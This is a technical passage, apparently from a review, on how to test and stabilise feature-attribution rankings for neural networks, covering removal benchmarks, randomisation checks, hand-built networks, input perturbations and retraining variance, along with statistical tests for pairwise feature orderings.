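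They then tested this concern on images by blurring attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses no information about the network beyond what the map already contains, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. One reason is that blurred maps remove connected patches, which destroy more of an image than scattered pixels do. The effect is large even for random rankings. On photographs of birds, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

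| Random removal | 10% of the image | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One rectangular block | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

Blurring can also improve a map legitimately, because averaging neighbouring scores reduces noise and may rank the important regions higher without adding any information. The experiment can't separate this benefit from the effect of patch shape. A fairer comparison would blur all the maps equally and include random blocks as well as random pixels, so that a method doesn't score higher just for producing patches.

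Retraining can also fail to separate the methods. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied ROAR to five methods on two tabular datasets, replacing the features with the highest average scores. The measure is the area under the accuracy curve as the share removed goes from 0 to 50 per cent, and lower is better:

| Method | Income data | Credit card data |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
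| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The areas under the accuracy curves for the best and worst methods differ by about 0.007 on the income data and 0.009 on the credit card data. The two best methods on the first dataset are the two worst on the second. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. But dividing the areas by 0.5 gives an average accuracy of 79 to 80 per cent on the income data, compared with 81.5 per cent before any removal. Removing up to half of the features barely reduced the new networks' accuracy under any ranking, so the test was unlikely to distinguish a good ranking from a poor one. Scoring a random ranking would show whether the test could detect any difference.

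### Replacing the network's weights

An edge detector can produce a convincing map of a photograph without using the network. Adebayo and co-authors designed a test to catch attribution methods that do much the same, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018):

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace its weights with random ones. The tester can replace all of them at once, work backward from the output one layer at a time, or randomize a single layer and keep the others.
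3. Compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are.

If the map barely changes, it cannot explain what the network learned in training. A second version of the test trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed. The z+ rule of LRP is open to the same criticism because its map hardly depends on the later layers.

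The result depends on how the tester measures similarity. The original study used rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. For methods that multiply by the input, a small example shows how much the treatment of signs matters. Take four pixels with values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that randomizing the weights changes only the signs of some slopes:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
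|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, trained weights | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient × input, random weights | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

When features are ranked by absolute score, the two rankings are identical (rank correlation 1), so the method seems not to depend on the weights. Ranking by signed score lowers the correlation to 0.2, which makes the method seem to depend on them.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between an image classifier's original IG maps and those produced after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The paper notes that the outcome can depend on the randomization technique, and suggests that random weights may make a network's gradients noisier. If so, some of the fall in similarity may come from added noise rather than from a method's sensitivity to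 what the network had learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports more similarity for its own maps under Pearson correlation than under rank correlation.

When a method fails a randomization test on ordinary photographs, the photographs can be part of the reason. If a photograph contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object because there is nothing else to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore combines two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit. It trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and compares their maps with those of a random network. On these images, guided backpropagation passes the test, as does the ordinary gradient.

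Even a clear pass on the test is weak evidence that a ranking is correct. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce completely different scores after every change to the weights, so it would pass easily despite producing worthless rankings.

### Data and networks with known answers

If a researcher knows which features matter, no proxy is necessary. Katakam generated three datasets with 20 features from formulas, trained a network on each, and compared the attributions with scores derived from the formula. The table gives the average rank correlation with those scores:

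| Method | Linear formula | Few non-linear features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

These differences are far larger than those measured with ROAR on real data. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is gradient × input with a filter that keeps only the directions in which the network's gradients are consistently large across the training data.

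The figures understate how well the best methods did. In the linear dataset, 15 of the 20 features are irrelevant and tie at zero in the correct answer. A method that orders the five relevant features perfectly but gives the others small, unequal scores can reach a rank correlation of only about 0.76. Almost all of this comes from placing the five relevant features above the other 15. Reversing the order of the five would lower the correlation only to about 0.72, so rank correlation over all 20 features is a poor measure of how well a method orders the relevant ones.

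A more basic objection is that the formula describes the data, not the network. On the two non-linear datasets, the networks classified all the training examples correctly but only about 85 per cent of the test examples. They must have fitted some of the random errors in the training labels, and may have used the irrelevant features to do so. A method that gives those features a score could then describe the network correctly while disagreeing with the formula. Excluding misclassified test cases, as Katakam does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

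Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid it by setting the network's weights by hand. They built 14 networks that process a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Each returns 1 if the molecule contains a particular group of atoms, called a motif, and 0 if it doesn't. For each of the 14 tasks, the network made no errors on the molecules with the motif or on more than five million without it. Setting an atom's inputs to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, so IG also has a meaningful baseline.

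Matuszek and colleagues counted a method as perfect on a motif if it scored every atom in the motif above every other atom, in every tested molecule that contained the motif. They tried two versions of each network's final layer. IG was perfect on 1 of the 14 motifs with a layer that takes the maximum over the atoms, and on 11 with a smoother layer, more than any of the other six methods. Gradient × input was perfect on none with the smoother layer, because the slope there is zero once the network has found the motif.

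IG failed in about 15 per cent of cases for one of the three remaining motifs, and in just two molecules for another. Matuszek and colleagues traced the errors to atoms that affect the output only partway along the path. A simpler function works in a similar way:

f(a, b) = min(1, a + ab)

The inputs a and b are each 1 if their atom is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 whenever a is 1, regardless of b, so b never matters for a real molecule. IG moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together. Until they reach about 0.62, the output is still below 1 and b helps raise it. IG therefore scores a at 0.81 and b at 0.19. These scores already add up to 1, and using more steps would only make them more precise. The leave-one-out scores are 1 for a and 0 for b.

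The researchers then built a second network for one motif. Its predictions matched the original's on every real molecule, but its IG scores were spread over irrelevant atoms. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which requires equal scores only for networks that agree on all inputs. These two differ at the fractional inputs along the path, so their agreement on real molecules does not guarantee matching IG scores.

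Hand-built networks show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks. For this reason, Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank attribution methods. Their test also checks only whether the motif's atoms rank above the others. It defines no correct order for the atoms within the motif, so a perfect result doesn't show whether the first atom should rank above the second.

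### From the top features to a full order

Most of the other tests have the same limitation. The test in *ICE* keeps or discards a fixed share of the tokens, so reordering the top 20 per cent of the ranking would not change the result. The test can support the claim that the top tokens matter more than random ones. The evidence is stronger if the result holds for both removal methods and several cut-offs.

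Deletion and insertion use the whole order, but their summary scores are not very sensitive to it. Consider a model that adds up five features with effects of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Removing them in the correct order gives a normalized area of 0.367:

| Order of removal | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.367 |
| 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 0.380 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.633 |

The second ranking has the wrong feature in first place, but the area under its deletion curve is almost as good as the best ranking's. A ranking can therefore get an excellent deletion score despite mistakes at the very top. ROAR tests the order of features even less directly, because it removes them in large blocks and measures the accuracy of newly trained networks. Its results support claims about which features carry information in the data. Randomization tests can rule out a method, but they can't support any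 particular ranking.

To show that one feature belongs above another, a user has to compare the two directly. If the ranking is meant to reflect the effect of removing each feature, the user replaces each in turn with several plausible values and checks that the same feature has the larger effect each time. Testing the top ten features takes only ten runs per replacement value, but fully ordering thousands of pixels would take thousands of runs, many of them to separate almost equal effects. Even then, the order would hold only for that network and that kind of replacement.

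### When agreement counts as evidence

Many users treat agreement between methods as a test of their rankings, but similar methods can share errors. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), for example, compares DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on a model that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The two methods rank the recording channels very similarly, which the paper describes as robust agreement about which channels matter. GradientSHAP averages gradients between reference inputs and the actual input, and DeepLIFT approximates a similar average in a single step. Both explain how the model's output differs from its output for a reference, so a poor choice of reference can cause the same errors in both.

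Two methods can even agree perfectly and both be wrong. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂

at the input (2, 1). Gradient × input and LRP-0 both give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.1, so both rank x₂ first. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only 0.1. Since the two methods are the same calculation in a ReLU network, adding LRP-0 to a comparison that already includes gradient × input provides no new evidence.

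Agreement between methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. A gradient can miss a saturated feature because it relies on slopes. A deletion test doesn't use slopes, but it can mislead when the altered input is strange, a problem the gradient avoids by using only the original input. If a gradient ranking and single-feature deletion tests with two kinds of replacement all produce the same top five features, a shared error is much less likely.

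## Repeating the attribution to see which orderings hold

A single method can contradict itself. The same calculation on a slightly noisier photograph, or on a second network trained on the same data, may put the features in a different order. To find out which parts of a ranking are reliable, a user can repeat the attribution under changes that should not matter and keep only the orderings that survive:

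1. Write down the claim, such as "blood pressure matters more than age", and decide whether it concerns one network or the data.
2. List the changes that should leave the claim true.
3. Recompute the scores under each change, many times if the change is random.
4. For each pair of features, count how often the order reverses.
5. Report the orderings that hold, and describe the other pairs as undecided.

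The list of changes in step 2 depends on the claim. If a lender's network has rejected an applicant, the explanation concerns that network, so a retrained network's ranking of the features is irrelevant. The changes worth trying are more integration steps, equally suitable baselines and tiny changes to the input. A biologist who uses a network to find molecules that respond to an infection is asking about the cells, and an ordering that reverses when the network is retrained is poor evidence about them.

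Caraker and colleagues simulated loan decisions with 25 tree-based models and five correlated income fields. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection varied between models. Each reason may correctly describe the model it came from, but an applicant whose top reason switches between salary and bonus can't tell which matters more in the data.

### Small changes to the input

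Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to photographs that alter the attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They limited the change in each pixel so that a viewer would not notice it. One version of their attack lowers the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another moves the centre of the attribution map, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs and measured the change in attribution by rank correlation and top-k overlap. The gradient, IG and DeepLIFT were all vulnerable.

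These attacks preserve only the label. The class score may still change, in which case some change in the map is legitimate. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, closed this gap by keeping all the class outputs nearly constant. Their search looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, g is the list of outputs and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The slopes of a ReLU network are constant within each linear region, so they give the search no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth curve during the search and tested the finished image on the original network.

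They used this attack to give a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat. It worked on six attribution methods, including gradient × input, IG and LRP with the z+ rule. In 100 trials per method on the image classifier VGG-16, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

An attack finds the worst case, so someone with no reason to suspect manipulation learns more by adding random noise of the size that the camera or laboratory instrument produces. If the person who supplies the image could gain from a misleading explanation, the user should compare the image's map with the average map of several noisy copies. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this averaging restores a manipulated image's original map as the noise increases, so a large difference between the two maps is a warning sign.

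### Curvature and smoothing

The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If this surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a great deal without changing the output.

The level sets of the function √(x₁² + x₂²) are circles around the origin. Moving 0.16 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which reverses the ranking of the two features. Moving the same distance along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by less than one degree.

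Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks that use softplus, the smooth curve ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, in place of ReLU. If two nearby inputs have the same output, and the gradient does not come close to zero between them, the gradient's direction changes by at most

|λ| · d ≤ βC · d

where λ is the greatest curvature of the surface, d is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and C depends on the weights. A large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and the bound then becomes too loose to be useful.

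The bound also guarantees part of the ranking. If the vector of scores moves by a Euclidean distance of at most B, two features whose scores differ by more than √2 · B keep their order. For a trained network, however, the constants in the bound are usually too hard to compute.

The bound suggests defending against manipulation by computing the attribution with softplus and a β of about 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes 10 to 50 of each. For a one-layer network, the two methods give the same result if SmoothGrad uses a suitable kind of noise. Smoothing recovered the original maps of manipulated images for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but with less success.

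Smoothing stabilises the scores more than their order. Take the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), whose IG ranking reverses between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) although the output stays at 1. Written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the function has these gradients:

| | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.5025, 0.4975 | 0.4975, 0.5025 |

The smoothed scores barely move, but the ranking still reverses. Smoothing helps by making the near tie visible in the scores, though a user who looks only at the order would miss it. The smoothed scores also describe a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

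Developers can instead reduce the curvature of the network itself. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes three ways to do this during training. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, flattens the angles between linear regions. Softplus activations round off the kinks, and a penalty on second derivatives reduces curvature around the training examples. These measures don't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

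### A more stable version of IG

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how IG divides the output change at each step of the path. Their method, ERIG, gives feature i the share

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the feature's slope and τ is a setting called the temperature. IDGI, described earlier, divides the change in proportion to gᵢ² itself.

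To measure stability, Myana and colleagues added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest distance that the map moved. The table gives these distances, where lower is better, and insertion scores, where higher is better:

| Method | Map change, ResNet101 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Map change, ViT-Base | Insertion, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.6872 | 0.395 | 0.4678 | 0.535 |
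| SmoothGrad | 0.1391 | 0.183 | 0.0452 | 0.367 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.492 | 0.0093 | 0.692 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.489 | 0.0003 | 0.693 |

Across 11 networks and three measures of stability, ERIG was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, but on tests that depend only on the ranking, its average lead on ImageNet was 0.44 per cent.

These figures measure how far the scores move, which is a poor guide to whether their order changes. Suppose two features have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, and the output rises by 1. IDGI gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.1. ERIG, with the recommended temperature of 3, gives them 0.507 and 0.493. If a small change to the input swaps the slopes, both rankings reverse, even though the ERIG scores move only one sixtieth as far as the IDGI scores.

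Raising the temperature brings the shares closer together. At the extreme, every feature gets the same score, so the scores are perfectly stable but provide no ranking. ERIG also gives a share to features with a slope of zero, so a feature that never affects the output can receive a score. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness. Anyone reporting an order should check its stability with rank correlation or top-k overlap.

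### Networks that differ only away from the data

Changing the network can also change the explanation. Real data usually occupy a thin part of the input space, and two networks can agree there but have very different slopes in directions that lead away from it. For example, if two features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example in the data, the functions x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ make identical predictions on the data, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10).

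*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows how this freedom can be used to deceive. It applies a theorem from geometry that lets a function on such a thin surface be extended to the whole space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. A developer who wants to hide a network's reliance on a feature could therefore train a replacement that behaves the same on the data but produces a more acceptable explanation.

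Networks can also differ in this way when no one intends to deceive. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different functions that fit the data.

### Ranks across training runs

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, measured how much attributions on biological data vary when a network is retrained. They trained networks to distinguish lung cells infected with influenza from healthy ones by the molecules the cells contain, and scored each molecule's importance with a version of SHAP that adapts DeepLIFT. They trained each setting ten times, with different starting weights and different neurons switched off at random during training.

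Even the molecules with the best average ranks ranged from the top 1 per cent to the middle of the list between runs. Others were near the bottom in most runs but occasionally near the top, so a researcher who did only one run could have reported them as discoveries. With only 60 samples and thousands of molecules, many different networks can fit the data, and larger datasets may produce steadier ranks.

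Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 features of pure noise to one type of measurement. The more noise they added, the less the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original. Adjusting the layer sizes to compensate made the rankings more stable when one part of the network started with layers of 128 neurons, but less stable when it started with 512. They found no reliable rule for choosing layer sizes and recommend inspecting each molecule's ranks over several runs.

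The top-ranked molecules were still useful as a group. In a harder task with four classes, the networks had an average AUC of 0.71 or 0.76, depending on how they combined the types of measurement (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A simpler model that used only the top 10 per cent of molecules reached 0.75 and 0.71. Someone who only needs a small set of good predictors may not care that another run would have chosen a different set, but it matters to someone deciding which molecule to study first.

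### Why no ranking fits every network

Caraker and colleagues prove that better attribution methods can't remove this variation when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider three requirements for a ranking:

- Faithful: if a network scores A above B, the ranking puts A above B.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every network.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output difference.)

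Suppose that one network scores A above B and another, equally good, scores B above A. No ranking can then meet all three requirements:

1. A complete ranking must decide the pair. Say it puts A above B.
2. A stable ranking must put A above B for the second network too.
3. The second network scores B above A, so a faithful ranking must put B above A, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts B above A instead, the first network produces the same contradiction.

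The proof is short because it assumes that networks disagree about the order of features. Collinearity explains why they disagree. If two correlated features, A and B, play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, swapping them turns a network that ranks A above B into an equally good one that ranks B above A. Each order then appears in half of all training runs.

Correlation makes the order of two features unstable only when they are also about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48 per cent of comparisons between runs. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, changed order in only 2 per cent. A set of real loan records had correlations as high as 0.86 but no unstable pairs.

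The theorem doesn't prevent us from explaining one fixed network, because that explanation doesn't have to be stable under retraining. But a ranking meant to describe the data has to leave some pairs of features unordered.

### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, 71 of which had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They trained 20 models on each dataset and called the dataset unstable if the less common order of any correlated pair appeared in more than 10 per cent of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. In their introduction, they describe this as the "most important feature" changing in 68 per cent of datasets, but they counted reversals anywhere in the ranking.

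They consider 68 per cent a conservative figure, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the survey can also overstate instability. A pair that reverses in only 5 per cent of models has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If 30 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one crossed it would be about 90 per cent. This may partly explain why 93 per cent of the datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35 per cent of the smaller ones.

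The whole survey used XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees. The only comparable evidence on neural networks comes from small networks trained on the breast cancer data, which have 435 pairs of features:

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 50 XGBoost models, TreeSHAP | 37% |
| 20 neural networks, KernelSHAP | 87% |
| KernelSHAP repeated on one neural network, 50 reference cases | 11% |
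| KernelSHAP repeated on one neural network, 200 reference cases | 4% |

The last two rows show that random error in KernelSHAP accounts for only a small part of the 87 per cent. Some of the variation comes from using different test cases for different models. When the researchers gave all the XGBoost models the same training and test cases, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 per cent. The theorem applies to IG and LRP rankings whenever networks disagree, but these experiments don't show how often that happens in large networks.

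### Keeping only unanimous orderings

Instead of a full ranking, a user can report a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep "A above B" only if every well-performing model agrees. Suppose three equally accurate networks give these scores:

| Network | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 1 |
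| Second | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3.5 | 1.33 |

All three networks score features 1 and 2 above feature 3, so the user keeps those two orderings. The second network reverses features 1 and 2, so the user leaves that pair undecided. The average ranks feature 1 above feature 2, which hides the disagreement. Any ordering that all the networks share also holds in the average, so the partial order only removes orderings from the average ranking.

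Laberge and colleagues also require each feature's score to have the same sign in every model. They demonstrate this with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and so did the average. The fifth did not, but it had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to ignore it. The partial order keeps only the claims that x₁ and x₂ each rank above x₃. It leaves out x₄, which has no effect on the correct answer, because the sign of its score varied across the networks.

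Requiring every network to agree on the order of two features prevents the circles that majority voting can produce. If three networks rank the features ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

The user must set a limit on how much error a model may have and still count as performing well. A higher limit admits more models, so fewer orderings hold in all of them. Laberge and colleagues plot the number of statements that hold in every model against the limit and choose a point after which the number falls only slowly. For a model of house prices between about 50,000 and 500,000 dollars, they allowed 200 dollars more than the smallest possible error. Even then, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price of the cheapest house in some models but not in others, although the best-fitting model gave it a clearly negative score.

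For additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check every model within the limit by solving an optimisation problem. For neural networks, a user has to train a sample, which may not include any networks that reverse the ordering. If one in ten good networks reverses an ordering, a sample of three will show no reversal 73 per cent of the time. It takes 29 networks to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

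### Testing a pair of features

A statistical test can take the size of the disagreement into account. Caraker and colleagues use a paired test:

1. Train M networks that differ only in their random seeds or in other ways that should not matter.
2. In each network, subtract B's score from A's.
3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of these gaps.
4. Compute Z = |mean| / (standard deviation / √M).

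The test is paired because it compares two scores from the same network. If all features score high in one network, subtracting one score from the other removes most of that excess.

Suppose the mean gap across 25 networks is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then Z = 0.02 / (0.08/5) = 1.25, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the user should report a tie, meaning that the order is undecided, not that the features are equally important. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean gap runs from about −0.013 to 0.053. With few networks, the threshold should come from the t distribution, which gives 2.06 for 25 networks and 2.78 for five.

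A significant result concerns the average over many networks, not a single one. With 100 networks and the same mean and standard deviation, Z rises to 2.5 and the test favours A. But if the gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance that any one network puts B first is still

Φ(−0.02/0.08) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 40 per cent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Caraker and colleagues state that a Z of at least 1.96 limits this chance to about 2.5 per cent. Their own formula contradicts this, since with 25 networks a Z of 1.96 corresponds to a chance of about 35 per cent. Reducing the chance to 2.5 per cent would require a Z of 9.8.

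They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models when the order of a pair of features is unstable. On artificial data, this reduced reversals between averages to below 1 per cent. For the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, averages of 25 models still gave the less common order 30 per cent of the time. The reported rate for averages of 50 was zero, but the study had only 50 models, so every average of 50 distinct models is identical.

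### Testing many pairs

The threshold of 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of a false ordering for one pair. Ten features form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally important, a user would expect about two false orderings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of pairs, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 for 45 pairs and 3.9 for the 435 pairs formed by 30 features. If the gaps are close to normally distributed, there is then at least a 95 per cent chance that all the reported orderings of average scores are correct.

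Testing fewer pairs makes the correction less severe. To claim that three particular features out of ten are the top three, a user needs to compare each of them with the other seven, which takes 21 tests instead of 45. The user should choose the three from one batch of networks and test them on another, because features chosen and tested on the same batch may have scored high there by luck.

Each guarantee covers only the changes it was designed for. The curvature bound applies to small changes to the input of one network, while the paired test applies to retraining and assumes that the trained networks are a fair sample. Caraker and colleagues also cite work by Herren and Hahn on statistical inference for rankings and by Jin and co-authors on stability certificates. None of these guarantees corrects a poor baseline, because the same error can recur in every repetition.

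### What repetition costs

Repeating an attribution on noisy inputs is fairly quick. Twenty noisy copies, with 50 IG steps each, take 1,000 gradients in total. Retraining is also practical for small models. Caraker and colleagues tested a 500-feature dataset with 20 tree models in under two and a half minutes.

The number of runs needed to certify an ordering provably grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap, so halving the gap requires four times as many runs. In the earlier example, the formula implies about 90 networks for a two-thirds chance of detecting the gap of 0.02. A pilot with five networks gives a rough estimate of this number, which can be enough to show that settling the order isn't worth the expense. For a large language model, even one extra training run may be infeasible.

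Fine-tuning a pretrained model several times takes less computation, but it may understate how much separately pretrained models would differ, because every copy starts from the same pretrained weights. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT with five random seeds and ranked words by their attention weights. By the 10 per cent standard, 14.5 per cent of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. When they instead added random noise to the model's attention weights, 88 per cent were unstable, but this may exaggerate the variation if the noise made the model's predictions worse.

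Correlated features can be scored as a group instead of ranked individually. A lender could report the total score of all the income fields without ranking salary against bonus. With signed scores, the total stays the same when attribution shifts from one field to the other, so a stable estimate takes fewer training runs. A user who cannot retrain the network can still report the ranking as a description of the one network that produced it.
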